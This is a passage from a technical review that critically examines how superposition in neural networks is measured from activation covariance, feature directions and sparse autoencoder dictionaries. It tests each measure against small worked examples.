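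One network can use both strategies. A linear decoder reached a recovery score of 0.98 for the names of the months, even though none of their directions were perpendicular. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had recovery scores above 0.5 on ordinary text but near zero when the word was the only active input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test inputs containing it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

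In a network with 800 dimensions, using a lenient recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one. Together, that is about 5.7 words per dimension. They also found that words with recovery scores below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters, so such clusters are not evidence that the network represents each word accurately.

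When each input contained a longer passage, more features (words) were active at once, but fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance, so the data's apparent dimension fell. The set-up is deliberately simple, with one linear encoder and a decoder that reuses its weights, so these numbers do not carry over to large language models. However, Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer.

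### Shared word forms

Scores based on neuron overlap have a related problem because two inputs that contain the same feature can activate the same neurons, even if no two features have overlapping directions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested how much of the overlap comes from shared word forms, such as "bank" in a sentence about loans and in another about a river.

The experiment compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design that varied whether the target words were the same and whether their meanings were the same. It used 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with hand-labelled word meanings, and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each pair, it measured the similarity between the two vectors of MLP neuron activations, recorded at the end of the target word in each sentence.

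Sentences with the same word and the same meaning had the most similar activations, and sentences that shared neither had the least. In between, sentences that shared only a word had more similar activations than sentences that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, their average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the range from the most to the least similar condition. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

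They conclude that standard metrics count some word-form overlap as superposition. Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words, so it doesn't estimate how much superposition scores are inflated in general.

A code without superposition can reproduce the pattern. Suppose each activation vector is 2w_word + w_meaning, where all word and meaning directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Two sentences then have a cosine similarity of 4/5 if they share only the word and 1/5 if they share only the meaning. The ratio is 0.6. So word-form overlap is not evidence for or against superposition, since a network could also store the word features in superposition.

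Sparse autoencoders do not remove the effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the dictionary entries active for an ambiguous word responded similarly to both meanings. A dictionary four times larger gave similar results in GPT-2. Some of these entries may correctly represent the word itself rather than one of its meanings.

Repeated words affect covariance scores as well as cosine similarity between sentences. Inputs with the same word tend to have larger dot products, which raises ‖Σ‖_F². Suppose a layer with at least 1,000 dimensions represents each word with its own vector, all perpendicular and of equal length, and each token activates exactly one of them. With the same network, the participation ratio is 99 for a text that uses 100 different words equally often and 999 for a text that uses 1,000.

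### Comparing networks on the same data

Running both networks on the same text holds Σ_f fixed across them only if they represent the same features with the same values, up to a common scale. The word autoencoders meet this condition because their inputs are the features, so any difference in score between two of them comes from W.

Even then, the difference may not reflect packing. For a given number of uncorrelated features with equal variance and unit-length directions, a higher participation ratio means less total interference. This does not hold when features are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, overlaps of the same size, 0.5 and −0.5, gave participation ratios of 1.07 and 1.6. The comparison also requires knowing the number of features, which the covariance matrix does not determine.

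Separately trained language models probably fail the condition, because they can differ in which features they represent and how strongly. For example, in Ait Hou and Hwa's results for three 12-layer models on the same sentences, the word-form ratio at layer 6 was 0.42 in GPT-2, 0.37 in BERT and 0.25 in ELECTRA. In the last layer it was 0.29, 0.21 and 0.54, so ELECTRA went from the lowest to the highest.

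Results for other scores are mixed. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances between activations are. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, these distances were less tree-like for a set of programming problems than for a set of mathematics problems. In the version trained for coding, the programming problems had the most tree-like distances of the tested datasets. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) examines the rank of the memory matrices in individual attention heads. Each head's rank stayed high or low across Wikipedia text, code and mathematical papers. Neither is a covariance score, but the results suggest that comparisons between parts of one model may hold up better across datasets than comparisons between models.

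Two networks measured on the same number of inputs can still have different sampling bias, because activation lengths may vary more in one network than in the other. Suppose a researcher measures two networks on the same 10,000 inputs, and both have a true participation ratio of 500. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, the uncorrected score is about 476 for a network in which all inputs produce activations of similar length, but about 333 for one in which a tenth of the inputs account for nearly all the activity.

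If two layers have the same width, their networks are given the same inputs, and the scores are corrected for sampling bias, a clear difference in score shows that the layers' activations have differently shaped distributions. Attributing that difference to packing also requires knowing that the features, their variances and their correlations are the same in both networks, and having a model of how the feature directions are arranged. Toy networks with chosen inputs come closest to meeting these requirements, but a researcher using them already has W and can directly test how many features a decoder recovers.

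## Published attempts to read superposition from activation statistics

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) is the most developed attempt to infer a network's coding scheme from its activation covariance. It treats each layer as a noisy communication channel and examines how much of the layer's capacity goes into redundancy, repeated information that lets the network recover from noise. The method does not count features, but the paper links redundancy to polysemanticity and superposition, and later work cites it for that link.

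### Redundancy and the decay of the eigenvalues

The inference starts from the eigenvalues of Σ, sorted from largest to smallest. If a layer copies the same information into many neurons, those neurons vary together, so a few principal axes hold most of the variance and the eigenvalues fall steeply. The eigenvalues fall slowly when every neuron carries different information. Real spectra lie in between and often roughly follow a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^α for some negative α. Marshall and Kirchner estimate α for each layer and take a more negative value as a sign of more redundancy.

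Their reference point, α = −1, comes from neuroscience. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) describes the original experiment, in which Stringer and colleagues showed images to mice, recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex and found eigenvalues that decayed with this exponent.

The exponent and the participation ratio both summarize the same eigenvalue spectrum. For 1,000 neurons whose spectrum follows the power law exactly, exponents of −0.7, −1 and −1.3 give participation ratios of about 190, 34 and 9. But Marshall and Kirchner fit only the 10th to the 50th eigenvalues, so the nine largest don't affect their estimate. With an exponent of −1, making the first eigenvalue 100 times larger would leave the fitted exponent unchanged and reduce the participation ratio from 34 to 1.13.

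They applied the method to an image autoencoder built on ResNet-18. The methods section lists CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, as the training data, but the main text lists ImageNet. The exponent was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle layers and fell to −1 or below in the final layers, where the power law fitted less well. They concluded that the early and late layers are more redundant than the middle ones. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the exponent stayed at or above −1 throughout.

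None of this distinguishes a layer in superposition from one that isn't. Marshall and Kirchner call a code monosemantic if inputs do not share neurons and polysemantic if they do. Superposition codes are polysemantic codes in which inputs and activation patterns do not match one to one. In their diagrams, losing neurons destroys information in both the monosemantic and the superposition code, because neither has spare copies. On their account, then, slow decay fits a layer with one feature per neuron as well as a layer in superposition.

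A steeply decaying spectrum is just as ambiguous. Suppose four neurons hold two independent features, each copied once, so that h = (f_1, f_2, f_1, f_2). A second layer has the same structure, but its neurons hold the two coordinates of the pentagon code, which carries five rare features, in place of f_1 and f_2. In both layers, Σ has two equal nonzero eigenvalues and two zeros, and removing any one neuron loses no information. The spectrum correctly shows that each layer repeats everything once, but the first layer holds 0.5 recoverable features per neuron and the second holds 1.25.

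The paper's direct evidence about feature packing does not use the covariance matrix at all. It calculates how many dimensions per feature a perfectly efficient code would need. Suppose each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise carries H bits, the same amount that one neuron can hold. The answer is

R = 1 − S + (−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S)) / H

with logarithms to base 2. At S = 0.9 and H = 32, R is 0.115, or 8.7 features per dimension. Marshall and Kirchner report that the approximation 1 − S fits the results of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder well, except where the network stuck to particular arrangements. Those results came from W, for a known set of features.

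### The random-projection test

Marshall and Kirchner also tested how smoothly activations change with the input. They showed the network a dot moving in a circle, projected the activations for each frame onto three random directions, and calculated the "action" of the resulting path, which is half the squared speed summed over time. A smooth path has a low action. Averaged over 1,000 projections, the action tended to be lower in layers with more negative exponents, and the paths seemed to change from jagged to smooth around α = −1.

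To explain this threshold, they derive

average action = ½ tr Σ = ½ (1^α + 2^α + 3^α + …)

The infinite sum converges only when α is below −1, but a real layer has a finite number of neurons, so its sum is always finite and varies gradually as α changes. With 1,000 neurons and a largest eigenvalue of 1, half the trace is about 12 at α = −0.7, 3.7 at α = −1 and 1.8 at α = −1.3. The trace also depends on the scale of the activations, so layers with the same exponent can have very different traces.

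A more basic problem is that the derivation uses the squared length of the projected activations, whereas the action is defined by their squared speed. Unlike the covariance matrix Σ, the action depends on the order of the frames. If activations go once around a circle in 100 equal steps, shuffling the frames leaves Σ unchanged but raises the action about 500-fold on average. In addition, the exponents came from natural images and the action from the moving dot. The formula therefore does not explain the link between them, which remains an observation about these networks.

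Random projections may still be useful for interpretation. Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 describe what made each random projection of GPT-2 XL's activations large, then scored how well another model could predict activations from the descriptions. Descriptions of the projections scored well in the layers where descriptions of single neurons scored poorly. This suggests that single neurons are poor units of explanation in those layers, which could be true simply because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, without any superposition.

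### What dropout adds

Dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, provides the best support for the redundancy interpretation. Suppose each layer loses a fraction D of its neurons. After N layers, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)^N of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep about 1 − D. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps about 11% and the error-correcting code can keep about 80%. Networks trained with dropout should therefore learn more redundant codes.

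Marshall and Kirchner found that higher dropout rates generally made the exponent more negative. At higher rates, random projections became smoother and explained more of the variance in the input. The spectra of the middle and late layers also developed a step, as expected if the network confined its code to some directions and left the others nearly empty.

But fewer features would steepen the spectrum too. If four neurons start with one feature each and only two features are kept, the participation ratio falls from 4 to 2, whether each remaining feature is copied to a second neuron or the other two neurons are silent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives some support to the explanation that there are fewer features, since dropout lowered its estimate of their number. The paper also treats redundancy under noise as a cause of polysemanticity that does not require superposition, and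 notes that effective rank and the participation ratio do not directly measure features per neuron.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, built on the redundancy claim without testing it. They measured the smallest share of a layer's neurons whose removal changes a language model's answer, expecting this share to be larger for questions within the model's specialty. They used this share to detect off-topic questions put to two medical models and improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by 2% to 37% over their baselines. The baselines used the same removal procedure, so the gains come mostly from combining several layers. The study supports neither the inference from eigenvalues to redundancy nor any estimate of feature packing.

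### Two conventions that point in opposite directions

Marshall and Kirchner assume that superposition codes lack redundancy, which would imply that superposition comes with slowly decaying eigenvalues and a high effective rank. *Superposition through Active Learning lens* instead associates superposition with neurons that resemble each other, which implies a low effective rank.

That paper compared two ways of training ResNet-18. The baseline network trained on the full dataset for 20 passes. The active-learning network trained in ten rounds, starting with randomly chosen images and then using those for which its predictions were least confident. Active learning was expected to reduce superposition.

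On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity was 0.927 with active learning and 0.885 for the baseline, and the similarities were less spread out with active learning. The paper treats both differences as signs of more superposition. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average was lower with active learning, at 0.254 compared with 0.310. By the paper's own rule, this suggests less superposition, although the spread was again slightly narrower. The paper still concludes that active learning increased superposition on both datasets, citing the greater overlap between image classes. That overlap could instead reflect a worse classifier, and the paper reports that the active-learning network performed worse overall.

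Two neurons can have high cosine similarity because feature directions overlap or because their mean activations are large relative to their standard deviations. Without centring, two uncorrelated neurons, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, have a cosine similarity of μ²/(μ² + σ²). A mean of about 2.8 standard deviations gives 0.885, and a mean of about 3.6 gives 0.927, so a change in the means could account for the entire CIFAR-10 difference. High similarity is also an odd sign of superposition because the paper's introduction describes features in superposition as lying along almost perpendicular directions.

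The online tutorial *Initial explorations* uses the opposite convention. It defines effective rank as the number of principal directions that account for about 99% of the variance, and interprets a higher value as more superposition. Its reasoning is that a layer that uses more of its directions must represent more features. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the weights of a 128-neuron layer had an effective rank of about 110, which the tutorial interprets as a high degree of superposition.

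The tutorial also applies the count to activations in ResNet-50, a larger image network. The effective rank fell from 92% of the number of channels (the counterpart of neurons) in the first layer to about 1% in the last. Much of this drop could come from the sample size, because the code keeps only one batch of small images, and in the last stage each image supplies a single value per channel. A batch of 128 images would limit the rank of a 2,048-channel layer to 128, or about 6% of the number of channels. Elsewhere, the tutorial states that a large gap between the number of neurons and the effective rank suggests high superposition, which reverses its own rule.

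Each convention fits some cases, because adding a feature can raise or lower the effective rank, depending on the feature's direction. The table compares five layers, each with four neurons and independent, rare features of equal variance. The simplex code has five unit directions that are equally far apart in four dimensions.

| Layer of four neurons | Recoverable features per dimension | Superposition | Effective rank | Mean squared correlation |
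|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature copied to every neuron | 0.25 | no | 1 | 1 |
| Two features, each on two neurons | 0.5 | no | 2 | 0.33 |
| Pentagon code, each coordinate on two neurons | 1.25 | yes | 2 | 0.33 |
| Four features, one per neuron | 1 | no | 4 | 0 |
| Five features in a simplex | 1.25 | yes | 4 | 0 |

Neither high correlation nor high effective rank is enough to show superposition. The layer with a single feature has the highest correlation but no superposition. Four features on separate neurons also have no superposition, yet their effective rank equals the simplex's and exceeds the pentagon's.

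The terms "dense" and "sparse" can add to the confusion. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) associates slow eigenvalue decay with a dense encoding and rapid decay with a sparse one. Sparsity here seems to mean that few directions have much variance, not that features are rarely active. The simplex has rarely active features but a completely flat spectrum.

For measures that use known features, it is clearer whether a higher value means more superposition. For a given number of features, the index in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* falls as the effective rank rises. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the participation ratio rises with the number of represented features, but it describes the lengths of the feature directions and can exceed m.

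### Comparing the activations of two networks

Second-order statistics also appear in research on whether two networks represent the same things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, asked whether networks with the same features can look different because those features are arranged differently. One of their measures pairs the neurons of two networks and averages the correlations within the pairs. If each feature has its own neuron in one network, while each neuron in the other mixes three features equally, the best match for a mixed neuron has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

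Rotation can lower this score without any superposition. If one network has two features on separate neurons and another has the same code rotated by 45°, the best correlations between their neurons are 1/√2, or about 0.71. A low score therefore indicates that the networks mix features differently, whether or not either has more features than neurons.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on 64 features, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. Even for features that both networks represented, almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Matching sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the score for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had fewer features in common.

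They repeated the test on pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers. The sparse autoencoders raised the score in three of the four layers tested and lowered it in the intermediate ResNet-50 layer. With linear regression, which can undo a rotation, dictionary entries generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. Dictionary entries also predicted brain responses to photographs better, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one subject, with similar patterns in three others.

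However, regression performed worse with dictionary entries for both networks than with neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy model. Longon and colleagues suspect that errors from the two autoencoders add up. They also acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder might construct new representations instead of recovering the network's own.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived formulas for two common measures that do not change under rotation. Representational similarity analysis takes the dot product of a network's activations for every pair of inputs, does the same for another network and correlates the two sets of values. Linear centred kernel alignment compares such products after centring. With many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, both measures approach

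similarity = tr(G_a G_b) / (‖G_a‖_F ‖G_b‖_F)

where G_a and G_b are the Gram matrices WᵀW of the two networks. The formula depends on how the features are arranged, even when both networks represent exactly the same ones.

In an extreme example, one network places five features around a pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another places them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Neighbouring features in one network are then two steps apart in the other. In tr(G_a G_b), each feature contributes 1 from its product with itself and 4 × 0.309 × (−0.809) = −1 from its products with the others, so the similarity is zero. Yet both networks represent the same five features equally well, and both have the covariance matrix 2.5σ²I.

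Random arrangements connect this similarity to the trace-to-norm ratio. If two networks represent the same d features along independent random directions, the average of tr(G_a G_b) is (tr G_a)(tr G_b)/d. Dividing by the norms gives

similarity ≈ (tr G_a / ‖G_a‖_F)(tr G_b / ‖G_b‖_F) / d = √(PR_a PR_b) / d

Liu and colleagues find that, for networks of equal width, the similarity is about m/d when the number of neurons, m, is much smaller than the number of features, d. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09, even if every feature is recoverable.

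The formula can also be solved for d, which neither covariance matrix determines by itself. But this requires both networks to have the same features in unrelated random arrangements. If they share only half their features, the estimate is twice the number of features each network represents. If their arrangements are identical, the similarity is 1 and the estimate is the participation ratio, which cannot exceed m.

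In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that networks sharing only some features could have higher similarity scores than more heavily compressed networks sharing all of them. The formula for random directions reproduces this result. If every network represents 1,000 features, two networks with 450 neurons each that share 70% of their features have a similarity of about 0.22. A network with 450 neurons and one with 150 that share all their features have a similarity of about 0.20.

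They then trained pairs of small networks to compress and recover 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. The alignment of raw activations fell as the layers became narrower, but the alignment based on recovered features stayed near 1 as long as the layers were wide enough for recovery. Sparse autoencoders trained without access to the true features nearly matched this result.

Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one layer's dictionary entries predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did, which they consider consistent with superposition. But they trained the two layers' autoencoders jointly, partly to rebuild each layer's activations from the other layer's entries. A nonlinear code trained to predict its target could outperform a linear map from the raw activations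 even without superposition.

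## Comparison with measures based on feature directions and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who knows the feature directions can count them, but cannot count them from the covariance matrix Σ. The directions are the columns of W in toy networks, but in trained networks the researcher has to estimate them from labelled examples of each concept or by training a sparse autoencoder.

### Counting features from the lengths of their directions

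In the toy autoencoder, a feature's direction usually has a length close to 1 if the feature is represented, and the length shrinks towards 0 if the feature is dropped. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖_F², is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and ‖W‖_F²/m is the number per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖_F², for networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, this number fell, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the 1/2 plateau, the network stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Thirty perpendicular directions and thirty perpendicular pairs of opposite directions are both tight frames, so the participation ratio would be 30 at both plateaus if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

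The per-feature dimensionality D_i gives a value for each feature rather than only an average. Elhage and colleagues found that these values cluster at fractions corresponding to particular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Networks often combine smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces, like the triangle and opposite pair in the earlier game example, so the average can be a value that no single feature has.

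*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a blind spot in D_i. In its example, two features have perpendicular unit directions and a third has a direction about a millionth as long, yet the third feature's D_i is 1. Bal's formula has |w_i|² in the numerator, where the original has |w_i|⁴. The original formula gives the third feature a D_i of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the blind spot comes from the altered formula.

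The same difference affects one of Bal's experiments, in which a toy autoencoder stored 160 features in 20 dimensions and each feature was active 1% of the time. Every feature scored about 0.08, which is below the cutoff Bal uses to flag features the network might have dropped. But the squared lengths averaged 1.40 and the reconstruction error was low, so Bal concluded that the network represented the features. Multiplying the score by the missing factor of 1.40 gives a D_i of about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 expected for a tight frame.

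This network also shows how ‖W‖_F² can overcount features. The squared lengths add up to about 224, so ‖W‖_F²/m is about 11.2, although the network has only 8 features per dimension. When features are correlated, ‖W‖_F² can undercount them. The principal-component autoencoder described earlier has ‖W‖_F² = m, even when correlations let it recover more than m features.

*Emergent phases of superposition* avoids the dependence on overall scale by taking the participation ratio of the squared lengths:

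r = (sum over i of |w_i|²)² / (sum over i of |w_i|⁴)

If k directions have the same length and the rest are zero, r = k. The formula closely resembles the participation ratio of WWᵀ. If T is the total squared overlap, now for directions of any length, then

PR(WWᵀ) = (sum over i of |w_i|²)² / (T + sum over i of |w_i|⁴)

The participation ratio of WWᵀ differs from r only in having T in its denominator. It cannot exceed m, while r can be as large as the number of features, d. For the pentagon, the participation ratio is 2 and r is 5. But r cannot be calculated from WWᵀ alone, because it requires the length of each column of W, and WWᵀ adds the columns' contributions together.

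The experiments used 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. All features were equally common and equally important, yet in narrow networks their lengths fell into two groups, one near zero and one of order 1. In wider networks, r was higher, until the networks represented every feature. The width needed for this grew roughly in proportion to Ē log(d/Ē), where Ē is the average number of active features. The ratio r/m was above 1 at every width and peaked around this transition. Once r has reached d, widening the layer lowers r/m.

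r undercounts directions when their lengths differ. Ten directions with a squared length of 1 and ten with a squared length of 0.25 give r = 14.7 and ‖W‖_F² = 12.5. Such differences are likely in practice, because in the same experiments common features got longer directions than rare ones when frequencies followed a power law.

### Overlaps between token vectors

A language model's output matrix contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation vector. The directions of these vectors are available without any probes or dictionaries. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a model has to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions.

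They studied the consequences in a toy autoencoder, counting a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the exact cutoff mattered little. They could move the network from representing about m features to representing nearly all of them by changing the weight decay. When nearly all features were represented, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They attributed this to the squared overlap between directions, which also falls as 1/m. They then analyzed four families of open language models and concluded that these models have strong superposition and agree quantitatively with the toy model.

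An average squared overlap near 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, is weak evidence of how many directions there are. In 1,000 dimensions, random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of 0.001, however many there are. The smallest possible average is 0.00080 for 5,000 vectors and 0.00098 for 50,000, so a tenfold increase in the number of vectors raises the minimum by only about 22%. The number of token vectors is the vocabulary size, which need not equal the number of features, since a model may represent many properties of a text that do not correspond to single tokens.

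### Labelled concepts in graph networks

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* estimates feature directions from labels. Graph neural networks process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules, by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. For each labelled concept, the study either trains a linear classifier and uses its weight vector as the feature direction, or averages the activations of all graphs in the class. A concept counts as a feature only if the network distinguishes it well enough. With classifiers, a randomly chosen positive example must score higher than a randomly chosen negative one at least 60% of the time.

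The superposition index is k, the number of concepts that pass this test, divided by the effective rank. For the pentagon, the index is 5/2 = 2.5.

The study pairs the index with the Welch-normalised overlap, which compares the average squared overlap q with two reference values. Let D be the effective rank, rounded up to a whole number. Random directions have an average of q_random = 1/D, and for k > D the minimum is q_min = (k − D)/(D(k − 1)). The score can be written as

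(q − q_min) / (q_random − q_min)

It is 0 for the least possible overlap and 1 for random directions. The pentagon is a tight frame, so its score is 0.

Like the index, the overlap score depends only on the spectrum and k, because the total squared overlap of unit directions follows from their number and the participation ratio by the earlier formula T = d²/PR − d. The study nonetheless presents the score as a check on the angles between features, which the index ignores. Placing two features on each of two perpendicular directions gives an overlap score of 0, the same as the pentagon, even though features that share a direction are indistinguishable.

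The count k depends on which concepts the researcher has labelled. If the researcher had labels for only two neighbouring features of the pentagon, k would be 2 and the index would be 1.01. The researcher could not tell from this result that the other three features existed.

The index can also be high when the layer has few features per dimension. In one experiment, networks with 16 neurons learned to detect rings of three, four, five and six nodes, which is 0.25 labelled features per dimension. Most runs still had an index above 1 and more overlap than random directions. In the architecture with the most overlap, 87.8% of runs had at least one pair of node-level directions with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. If one pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the directions are otherwise perpendicular, the index is 1.11.

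The table compares these measures on four codes. The first three carry independent, rare features of equal variance, and the features in the third are on/off. The fourth carries two features that always have the same value.

| Code | ‖W‖_F²/m | r/m | Superposition index | PR(Σ)/m | Recoverable features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features in two dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
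| Pentagon | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Two features on each of two perpendicular directions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical features, W = [1/√2, 1/√2] | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The measures based on directions distinguish the first two codes, while the participation ratio is at its maximum in every row. None of these measures shows that the features in the third code can't be recovered.

### Counting dictionary entries by their share of activation

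Without labels, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses the entries of a sparse autoencoder as features. It adds up the activation of each entry over all samples and divides by the total for the whole dictionary, which gives a share p_i for each entry. The effective number of features F and the superposition measure ψ are then

F = exp(−sum of p_i log p_i) and ψ = F/m

This is the formula for effective rank with shares of activation in place of shares of variance. If n entries share the activation equally, F = n. The dictionary can have more entries than the layer has neurons, so F can exceed m. For the pentagon with equally common features, a perfect five-entry dictionary gives F = 5 and ψ = 2.5.

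The paper calls F the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference and cites Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem concerns the average number of bits needed to transmit symbols drawn from a distribution, not the number of neurons a layer needs to hold several values at once. Five features that vary independently need five perpendicular directions to avoid interference, no matter how rare some of them are.

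When shares are unequal, ψ can therefore fall below 1 even though there is superposition. Suppose one feature of the pentagon is active 3.6% of the time and the other four are each active 0.1%, all with values uniform between 0 and 1 when active. A perfect dictionary then has one entry with a share of 0.9 and four with shares of 0.025. The entropy is 0.464, which gives F = 1.59 and ψ = 0.80, so there is no superposition by the paper's criterion. But the decoder that returns zeros whenever h lies off the five rays recovers every feature with a score of at least 0.96, so with a tolerance of 5% the code holds 2.5 features per dimension.

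The paper deliberately gives rare features less weight, and notes that a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones. ψ therefore measures both how many features the layer has and how evenly it uses them. The participation ratio of Σ has the same problem here. It drops from 2 to 1.14 because the common feature has about 35 times the variance of each rare one.

### The test on toy networks

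To validate ψ, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, varying the sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The paper then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 entries on 10,000 activation vectors from each network, as if the features were unknown. The resulting values of ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

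Those reference values came from the toy weights W, and the paper did not use a decoder to test how many features were recoverable. The entropy measure and ‖W‖_F²/m, when computed directly from W, both had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference. The result of 0.94 therefore shows that a dictionary can substitute for the true directions in these networks, but not that ψ equals the number of recoverable features per dimension. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every value would not have changed the result.

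The comparison showed a clear advantage over counting by length. Computed from the dictionary's weights, ‖W‖_F²/m ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, whereas the expected range was 1 to 4. The paper attributes the low values to the sparsity penalty, which changes the size of the weights.

The paper mentions the participation ratio and effective rank but does not test them on these networks. Algebra gives a rough idea of the result. When the features are dense, the network keeps the five most important at right angles, and their equal variances give a participation ratio of 5, the maximum for five neurons. As sparsity increases and the network packs in more features, the ratio can only stay the same or fall, while the reference value rises. A researcher could check this on the existing networks with almost no extra work by reusing the activation samples that were used to train the dictionaries.

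### Results in other networks

Real networks have no reference value for the count, so one check is whether it levels off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each input contained 12 bits and a signal selecting one of three tasks, and the network had to decide whether the sum of that task's four bits was odd or even. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 entries, the count levelled off with a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1 but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

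The plateau is evidence that the count can be stable, but only for some values of a setting the researcher chooses. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks under identical settings rather than interpreting the absolute counts.

Dropout reduced F by up to half in networks trained on the same tasks. The drop was sharper in narrow networks, and accuracy fell as well. The paper suggests that copying features across neurons leaves room for fewer features, but the networks might also have fewer features because they learned the task less well. The direction of the effect fits the steeper covariance spectra in Marshall and Kirchner's dropout experiments, but the two studies used different networks and neither measured both F and covariance spectra.

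Another experiment compressed the activations of transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions, starting from 45 for reversal. F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions dropped below those values, F fell with it, so ψ never rose above 1, and performance eventually collapsed. According to the paper, these tasks keep too many features active at once for superposition to work. The result is a useful negative control, but it can't show that ψ is better than effective rank, because effective rank never exceeds m in any network.

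The paper also tracked F in a small network learning addition modulo 53 during grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. F dropped sharply when the network generalized, and had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of model complexity. This was a single training run, and F could have dropped because the network had fewer features or because it used them less evenly.

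The only language model in the study is Pythia-70M, which has 512 neurons at each of the measured sites. The dictionaries came from earlier work and had 32,768 entries each. In the MLP output of layer 1, about 21,000 entries were active at least once. The main text gives F as 5,600, or about 11 features per neuron, but a figure caption gives the peak for the same layer as 10,000, or about 20 per neuron, and the text elsewhere also gives 20. The paper does not explain the difference, and no independent count exists to show which figure is right.

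By either figure, the dictionary finds many more features than there are neurons, which no eigenvalue score from Σ could do. How much to trust the larger number depends on whether the dictionary entries correspond to features.

### Missing, duplicated and unused entries

The feature splitting mentioned earlier is one reason for doubt. If each neuron in a layer carries one feature and the dictionary splits every feature into two entries with equal activation, then F = 2m and ψ = 2, even though the layer has no superposition.

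A dictionary entry with a ReLU also cannot be negative, so a feature that takes both signs needs two entries. If a single neuron carries one feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and the signs are equally common, then F = 2 and ψ = 2. The code [1, −1] with two on/off features gives the same value and, as shown earlier, can produce the same distribution of activations. Whether to count one feature or two therefore depends on what the researcher considers a feature.

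*Superposition as Lossy Compression* acknowledges that dictionaries trained from different starting weights can also give different counts for the same network, so its stability tests used three to five autoencoders for each configuration. Averaging over several dictionaries reduces the random variation but does not remove an error they all share.

Bal measured such errors in a test network with 32 known features in 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. Each dictionary had 128 entries. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest entry was at least 0.9. A dictionary limited to 4 active entries per input recovered every feature, while one limited to 13 recovered only 11% of them. Yet the second dictionary's reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would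 have selected the dictionary that missed most of the features.

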